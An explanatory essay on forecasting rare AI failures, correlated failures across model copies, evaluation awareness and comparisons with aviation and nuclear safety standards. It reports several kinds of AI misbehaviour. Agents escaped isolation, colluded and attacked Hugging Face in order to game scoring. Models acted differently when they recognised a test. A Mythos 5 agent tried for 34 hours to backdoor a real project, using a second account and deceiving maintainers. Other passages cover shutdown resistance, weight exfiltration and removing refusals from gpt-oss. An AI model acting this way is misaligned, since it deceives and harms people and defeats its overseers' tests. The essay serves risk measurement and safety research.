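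Jones and colleagues also studied ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. They had Claude write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered 107 two-choice questions under these prompts. Each question had one misaligned choice, such as seeking power, resisting a shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked it.

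On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a developer mainly needs a forecast when no prompt in the test has pushed the probability above 50%. On those questions, the forecast was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18, a much smaller advantage. The two methods did about equally well when the team combined the answers to ten questions into one measure.

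The straight-line method was much better than the baseline at forecasting how many system prompts would push the probability above 50%. Its average error was 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to open-ended work, because a model may act differently from how it answers multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts also predicted whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the more effective attack for the same cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

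### How much ten scores can tell

A line fitted to ten scores is uncertain even if the tail is perfectly straight. The estimated rate at which scores rise has a standard error of roughly 30% or more. In the worked example, a rate 30% lower would reduce the forecast for a million queries from 0.13% to 0.04%, and a rate 30% higher would raise it to 0.35%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many test sets halved the error, so a large part of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test.

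Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting ten scores also tends to make the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the highest score is on average rarer than assumed, while the tenth-highest is about as rare as assumed. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too steeply.

This helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were underestimates. Jones and colleagues assumed that an unbiased method would underestimate 50% of the time. But one query in $n$ exceeds $Q(n)$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds it is 63%. Someone who knew $Q(n)$ exactly and used it as the forecast would therefore underestimate the highest of $n$ elicitation probabilities 63% of the time.

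Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but a developer can't rely on the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail. If the true tail bends upwards, the forecast can be too low.

### Queries that the test never included

The forecast's most serious limitation is its assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers change their queries when they see what works, and people find new uses for a model after its release. Jones and colleagues didn't test the method under such changes.

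The forecast can fail even without a change. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that has an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no queries of this kind, and the developer could then get the same 0.13% forecast as in the worked example. A million queries in deployment would include about 100 of them, so the true worst-query risk would be at least 50%. The ten highest test scores could lie exactly on a straight line, so a good fit would not reveal the problem.

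Comparing the two sets of queries may not reveal the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of distance and still have very different extremes. A developer would have to compare the riskiest queries specifically, which a small test lacks.

### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used 85,601 distinct English prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their eleven models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

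For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. Within the Gemma family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

This is a warning about natural queries, but it isn't a close replication of the original study. The tests contained only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test in that study, and the reported factors come from the deployment size where each model did worst. Producing an offensive first word is also a different behaviour from giving dangerous instructions.

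Larger tests didn't reliably remove the error. In another experiment with the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the offensive-word score for ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. This is probably because the tail changes shape as queries become rarer, so a straight line fits some parts better than others.

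*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a judge model is to rate an answer as harmful, which is a better measure than the set phrase. The researchers took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30% of them as the test, and predicted the chance that the riskiest query in a new sample would exceed various thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%.

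That experiment supports the use of judged harm, but it hardly tests extrapolation. The larger group was only about 2.3 times as large as the smaller one, and almost every request had rewordings in both. The researchers also used the measured distribution directly instead of extending a line, so they could not predict a risk above the highest in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block adjustments that would reduce the error by making a prompt riskier. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

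The evidence from real messages is weaker. After the first attempts to train on toxic prompts, models replied mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those results in the method's favour. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The training also requires many scored prompts, and a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

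### Checking a forecast on live traffic

Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to extend to billions of queries, but their deployment sets were small enough to test directly. A convincing check would start with a random sample of recent user queries and a forecast, with a margin of error, that the developer fixed before release. It should measure harm in the whole answer rather than one phrase. OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often misbehaviour occurs with the rates seen after release, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the risk from the worst query.

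A forecast of the highest elicitation probability among a billion queries is hard to verify, because someone would have to find that query and sample many answers to it. A developer could instead measure the elicitation probabilities of a million random queries sent after the release and compare the highest with the forecast for a million queries. The highest value in a single sample depends heavily on luck, so the comparison would need many such samples and several releases.

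Aggregate risk is easier to check because its forecast gives an expected number of failures. In the worked example, a billion queries should produce about 60 failures, so finding 600 would show the forecast was far too low. For this check to work, false alarms from an automatic grader would have to be much rarer than real failures. It would also help to record whether each real failure came from a kind of query in the original test. If most didn't, a larger test of the same kinds of query would not have fixed the forecast.

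## Whether failures are independent chance events

A forecast of 60 failures in a billion queries treats those queries as draws from the same source as the test. If the draws are also independent, the actual count will fall between about 45 and 75 in 95% of cases. The expected number doesn't require independence, but it does require the failure probabilities to stay as they were in the test. They can change because opponents choose queries on purpose, customers find new uses for a system, or a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Failures are also not independent when one fault makes many copies fail together.

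### Opponents who search

Suppose a model fails only on queries with six unusual features, and each feature appears independently in one query in ten. The failure rate is one in a million, so someone sending random queries needs about a million attempts to find a failure. An attacker who can tell from each answer whether a feature helped can find the features one at a time, in about ten attempts each, or about 60 in total. The attacker can then reuse the failing query and publish it.

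From then on, the failure rate depends on how often people send that query. If it makes up one in 10,000 queries, the model fails about 100 times as often as the test indicated. The original figure was correct for ordinary queries, and a larger sample of them would not have revealed the problem.

A system can perform extremely well on average and still be easy to defeat. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games.

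### OpenAI's attack on its own model

When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), attackers can retrain the model as well as choose its inputs. Tests of the published version then measure a different system from the one attackers will use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore took the role of an attacker before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker was skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

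The team trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. On one set of questions about biological threats, the model intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

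The biology version was still worse than OpenAI's existing model o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests. It was about as good as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The security version also scored below o3, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of professional-level security challenges would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

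According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field, which contributed to the decision to release it.

The study gives a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, because a better search might find more. The team acknowledges that its training data were limited and its tools simple. It also didn't retrain competing open models, which may make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Calculating an average loss from the results would require knowing how many attackers would try and how much damage they would do, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins.

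### Use that changes after release

A failure rate can also rise when nobody is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about drug interactions and on nothing else, and one request in 10,000 is such a question. The overall failure rate is one in a million. If a pharmacy chain adopts the model and these questions rise to one request in 100, the overall failure rate rises to one in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

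An evaluator who recorded the failure rate for each kind of request can recalculate the average with the new shares. If each failure has a loss of 1, the 99% tail average, which allows for a hundredfold increase, was already one in 10,000. Neither method helps with kinds of requests that the test left out. Even OpenAI's simulation of deployment uses conversations from before the new model's release.

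The software around a model also affects how often it fails. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into the infrastructure around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A rate measured in one of these settings could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in the other.

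Giving agents longer tasks may raise their failure rate. OpenAI found that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The loss from each failure can also grow, because people who have seen a model succeed many times may stop checking its work and miss mistakes they would once have caught.

### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model misbehaves on one real task in 1,000 but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour about once in 10,000 tests. Running more tests only makes them more confident in that figure, which is ten times too low. If the model recognises 99.9% of tests, the estimate will be a thousand times too low.

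Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it was an evaluation. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older ones.

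Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The models also reacted to writing style. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed. Most of this effect remained after the researchers had the last nine messages rewritten, which is a concern for simulations that replace only the last reply.

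Researchers disagree about what makes a model good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) attributes this ability mainly to training in following instructions, based on a study of 37 open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the ability grew with model size. A model's answers may not reveal everything it detects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models.

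The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

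These results could all be correct, since they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. A test could also overstate the failure rate, because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model might behave worse when it realises that its actions have no real consequences. An evaluator therefore can't correct the measured rate with a standard factor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

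### Twelve hundred copies

Even if every probability is correct, failures may not be independent. Suppose a company runs 1,200 copies of a model, and each has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 12 a day, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, the count is usually between 5 and 19, and the average over the worst 1% of days is about 22. If a shared cause makes every copy fail on the same 1% of days, the average over those days is 1,200.

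Some failures could also come from a shared cause while others are independent. Suppose the shared cause occurs on only 0.1% of days, and independent failures make up the rest of the 1%.

| Cause of failures | Average per day | Average over the worst 1% of days | Chance that all 1,200 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | about 22 | $10^{-2400}$ |
| One-tenth shared | 12 | about 140 | 0.1% |
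| Entirely shared | 12 | 1,200 | 1% |

A weak link between copies is enough to make the total unpredictable. If $n$ copies each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

If the chance that a copy fails rises from 1% to 2% when another copy has failed, the correlation is about 0.01, and the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 12.4. As the number of copies grows, the standard deviation becomes negligible compared with the mean if failures are independent, but with this correlation it never falls more than 1% below the mean.

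Linked failures also make tests less informative. If 1,200 independent copies run for a day without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the daily failure rate at about 0.25%. If a shared cause decides the outcome for all the copies, the company has only one test result, and the limit rises to 95%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a computer-security test with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. METR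 concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The timing of the attacks is much stronger evidence that the failures were linked than the number of attackers, since 1,200 independent agents with a 58% chance of joining would produce about the same number. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join after one agent shared a discovery and another confirmed it. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, more than 90% soon took part. The attackers made up at most a few percent of all the agents in the test, but they were heavily concentrated in the group that could communicate.

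The agents also shared several problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it believes would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

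Some agents influenced others directly. One doubted whether it should take an unauthorised action but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. Better isolation might have prevented this influence, but all the copies would still have had the same training and lack of monitoring.

The incident is strong evidence against assuming that copies of a model fail independently, but it doesn't show how often linked failures happen in ordinary use. OpenAI says in its technical report that the main model was a research prototype not intended for release, and that the agents ran without the safeguards in its public products. METR's counts are also approximate. It had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and some agents may have joined the attack only briefly.

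### Shared models and insurance

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, study these problems mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, distinguish agents that influence one another from agents that merely depend on the same model. Influence has a threshold. Suppose each agent that misbehaves leads $R$ others to do so on average. If $R$ is below 1, one initial failure produces a total of about

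$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures. That is 2 if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. At 0.95 the total is 20, and above 1 the misbehaviour can spread through much of the fleet.

Dividing agents into separate groups can keep $R$ low, but it doesn't protect them from a fault in the model they share. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, adding more agents can't reduce the tail average below a minimum set by this shared exposure.

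A widely deployed model may also attract attackers. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way to break a model, and the attacker can then steal $1,000 from each company that uses it. With 500 companies the attack loses money, but with 5,000 it makes a profit of $4 million. Expected losses can therefore grow much faster than the number of companies, so multiplying the average loss per company in a small trial by the total number of companies would underestimate the total loss.

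Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention where harm is irreversible. This conclusion follows largely from their assumption that review comes too late to stop the harmful action. If OpenAI is right that its monitors would have detected the problem a day before the break-in, the assumption doesn't hold for every serious failure. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real systems.

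An insurer's worst-case loss depends on whether its customers' failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,200 companies that use the same model, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The worst 1% of years cost about $22 million on average if failures are independent, and $1.2 billion if one fault affects every customer. Since late 2025, some insurers have moved to exclude AI losses from their policies, partly because a single fault could cause thousands of claims and partly because they have few past claims to base prices on.

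### Putting attackers and shared faults into the average

Defenders of average loss can reply that all these examples use the wrong probabilities. An evaluator could treat a whole day of the fleet's operation as one contingency and include attacks, changes in use and shared faults among the possible conditions. If $z$ is one such condition and $L$ is the fleet's total loss that day, then

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_z P(z)\,E[L \mid z]$$

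For the 1,200 copies that share one cause of failure, the same probabilities give both the average of 12 failures a day and the tail average of 1,200, so an evaluator who models the shared cause will see the danger.

The method works well if past records show how often each condition occurs. Insurers, for example, treat a hurricane as one event that damages thousands of houses. A developer can also handle gradual changes in use by measuring failures regularly and updating the share of each type of request, as long as failures in the meantime are tolerable.

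The probability of an attack is harder to estimate because attackers respond to what the developer does. If the developer blocks one attack, attackers may switch to another. Repeated attack exercises can show how much effort a successful attack takes, but not how many people will make that effort.

An evaluator may have no record of a new kind of shared fault. If its daily probability could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, the expected number of failures from it is between 0.12 and 12 a day. The evaluator then has to guess a probability or use the highest plausible one, as in minimax. Test recognition is even harder to account for, because it distorts the data used to estimate the probabilities.

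Better records could help settle whether failures are independent. A company with 1,200 copies could count failures each day and compare how much the count varies with what independence predicts. If the correlation between copies' failures were 0.01, the variance would be 13 times as large as under independence, which a year of data should easily reveal. But a fault that occurs on average once in ten years has about a 90% chance of not appearing in that year. Showing that fleet-wide failures happen on fewer than one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years, and adding more copies would not reduce that time.

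Developers could check for test recognition by comparing how often specific misbehaviours occur in tests and after release, using the same graders and surrounding software. A large difference would show that the tests were misleading, though not necessarily that the model had recognised them.

Investigating incidents can provide evidence about shared causes before there are enough incidents for statistical analysis. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers run the models and examine their training data. Those researchers could check whether a single flaw in training caused several seemingly unrelated incidents.

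## What safety standards and AI evaluations report

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long had to judge systems before there were enough accidents to provide useful statistics. They limit how often severe failures may happen, and engineers rely mostly on analysis of a design to show that it meets the limit. AI companies usually publish failure rates from tests and describe their most severe risks in words.

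### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It says manufacturers should show that each such condition will occur less than about once in a billion flight-hours. For hazardous conditions, the next most severe class, the limit is once in 10 million flight-hours.

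The limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately. Regulators derived it from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one in a billion per flight-hour. The implied limit for the whole aircraft is therefore 100 times the figure people usually quote.

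Manufacturers can't fly enough test hours to confirm such a rate, so they calculate it from the design. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two channels fail in the same hour, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, this happens once in 10 billion hours, which meets the target. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the aircraft becomes uncontrollable about once in 10 million hours, and the design misses the target by a factor of 100. Engineers therefore search for shared causes. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

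Manufacturers follow a development standard, DO-178C, instead of giving software a failure rate in these calculations. For the most critical software, the standard requires them to trace every requirement to code and tests. Developers can't do this for a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than from code that someone wrote for each decision.

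### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used two benchmarks: damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. Analysts calculate these frequencies by listing the ways an accident could unfold and adding up the frequencies of all the sequences they thought of. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, that sequence damages the core once in a million years.

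Regulators also name accidents that a plant has to withstand. A long-standing US rule requires the metal around the fuel to stay below 1,204°C after a break in any cooling pipe, including the largest. The operator can't offset a failure in this scenario with good results in others.

British regulators' target is for accidents that kill 100 people or more to happen less than once in 100,000 years, and ideally less than once in 10 million. This is a tail measure, since it limits how often the loss reaches a stated size. It doesn't distinguish between an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 10,000.

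Navaie notes that nuclear regulators expect an explicit analysis of uncertainty, not just a single best estimate of the remaining risk. History supports their caution. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The reactors differed in design and many never had to meet the US benchmark, so this rate doesn't refute any particular calculation. But one tsunami caused three of the five by disabling the reactors' cooling at Fukushima.

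### Self-driving cars

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The death rate for American drivers that RAND used in its mileage calculation equals about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at 25 miles an hour. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show through driving alone that its vehicles meet the EU limit.

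The EU figure is an average loss with one death as the unit, so a crash that kills ten people counts as much as ten crashes that kill one each. International rules for automated lane-keeping add requirements for specific situations. If another car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver could have prevented.

| Requirement | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
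| Aircraft: each catastrophic condition below one in a billion flight-hours | Average rate for a named failure |
| Aircraft: no catastrophe from a single failure | Bound on named scenarios |
| US reactors: core damage below one in 10,000 years | Average rate of a severe event |
| US reactors: fuel temperature after a pipe break | Bound on named scenarios |
| British reactors: accidents with 100 or more deaths | Tail measure |
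| EU automated vehicles: one death per 10 million hours | Average loss |
| Lane-keeping: preventable crashes after a cut-in | Bound on named scenarios |

None of these requirements is a tail average like the one in the Basel rules for banks.

People disagree about whether a self-driving car that is safer than the average human driver is safe enough. Kalra and Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that it is. In nearly all the futures they simulated, allowing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for cars that were much better.

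One objection to comparing automated cars with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead refers to "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, also objects that a lower total can hide a shift of risk from some people to others. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people, 40 of them pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 80, 50 of them pedestrians. Ten more pedestrians would die even though total deaths fell. A regulator could set a separate limit for pedestrian deaths and still use the average for the total, so Koopman's objection seems a reason to add requirements, not to abandon the comparison with human drivers.

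### What AI developers publish

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The percentages in system cards can come from very different samples. OpenAI's simulation of deployment samples ordinary use, but many other tests use situations that evaluators designed to provoke failures.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a failure rate of 0.8% for the model on a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement on the same kind of test, but converting 0.8% into a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often users create situations like those in the test.

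The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute warns that the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. By the rule of three, a model that never continued the sabotage in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 3%, the same as the rate found for Opus 4.6.

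System cards also describe individual failures that testers found by searching for them. According to the notes on its system card, an early version of Mythos Preview looked for a way to cheat "while maintaining plausible deniability". Such a finding doesn't show how often the failure occurs, but it may reveal a cause that developers can fix.

Some failures appear only after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only once its staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but long tasks on a network were hard to test in that time.

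Even counting known incidents is difficult. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because the wider search deliberately included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. All four cases came from tests by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of mistake in the internet settings, so they are hardly independent.

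### Thresholds, pathways and safety cases

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle severe risks. They mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. For example, a company might require stronger safeguards if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a threshold is closer to a named scenario than to a failure rate, since the company doesn't have to estimate how many people would try to make one.

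Anthropic also publishes arguments about specific pathways to disaster, such as a model altering the results of safety research. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic said it didn't believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also acknowledged that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Readers can dispute each step of such an argument, but the argument can't cover a pathway nobody has thought of.

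The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring numerical estimates. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. They may give each estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and may use words instead of numbers. They also define the levels of risk they will accept, with a safety margin. The code sets no common numerical limit comparable to aviation's, so two companies can comply while accepting different levels of risk.

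OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers prepare safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of an unreleased model, before the release decision that most people associate with safety cases. Developers can't test a model they haven't trained, so the argument would have to rely on earlier models and on controls such as isolation and monitoring. Engineers can test those controls in advance by subjecting them to deliberate failures.

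For ordinary applications, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends two kinds of threshold. The first is a constraint, a list of failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall performance. If one occurs, evaluators should repair and retest the system. The second can be used where no absolute limit is available, and compares the system's average performance with that of its earlier versions or of people doing the same work.

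### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some directed at real people.

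Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. But this figure combines models that behaved differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, and the rest of the table follows from AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
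|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The intervals are valid only if the runs were independent, but one agent left public instructions and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two main models under matching conditions. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking them, and none of its rates applies to ordinary use.

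The 19 actions differed greatly in severity, and most were steps in one agent's effort to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent, running Mythos 5, kept trying for 34 hours. It replaced the code each time people objected, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. A bystander warned that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected the code.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the loss counts only actual harm, it is apparently zero in all 122 runs, and so are the average, the tail average and the maximum. If it also counts the harm that would have followed had the maintainer accepted the code, one run could account for most of the total. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, so there is good reason to record potential severity as well as actual harm.

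The specification was also incomplete. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. An evaluator who counted only breaches of stated instructions might have recorded no shortfall for some of the most worrying actions.

Anthropic later restarted the worst run many times from one point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% figure applies only to runs that reach that point. If one run in 43 reaches it, the overall probability of an attack is about 2%, but a single run is far too little evidence to estimate how often runs reach it.

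The replays still provide useful evidence about the cause, because if other models had attacked just as often, the situation would have been a more likely explanation than anything particular to Mythos 5. AISI (2026) investigated the model's alignment and also concluded that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. Evaluators can restrict internet access without knowing whether the true rate of attacks is 2% or 20%.

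### Half the time or four times in five

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who delegates a five-hour task to the model can therefore expect it to fail about half the time.

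METR obtains both figures from one fitted curve. If $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

For Opus 4.5, $h$ is 289 minutes, and the 80% figure implies that $\beta$ is about 0.41. Extending the curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about 7 seconds. This extrapolation is unreliable, because at 99% even one faulty task in 100 could account for all the failures. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task that someone could safely leave unsupervised.

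Both horizons measure average success on tasks of a given length, so neither measures tail losses. An unfinished task counts as one failure whether the model stopped harmlessly or deleted a customer's files.

### Keeping expected, stressed and tail loss apart

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, still define AI risk as a single average, the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. They propose a system that would continually estimate the sources of that risk, but acknowledge that it can't directly observe the probabilities of harmful outcomes or the losses.

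Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes reporting three quantities separately. Expected loss is the average. For harm that follows from a failure, it is

$$P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm}]$$

Each factor in the expected loss needs its own evidence. If an agent attempts a forbidden payment in 1% of tasks, a separate check misses 2% of these attempts, and each missed payment costs $500, the expected loss is 10 cents per task. Improving the check lowers the miss rate even if the agent keeps attempting forbidden payments.

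Stressed loss is the loss in a named severe but plausible scenario. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the scenario's probability, but has to list the assumptions. Srivastava requires at least one such scenario for every severe or irreversible consequence, and for any system that can act at scale, even if the expected loss is low.

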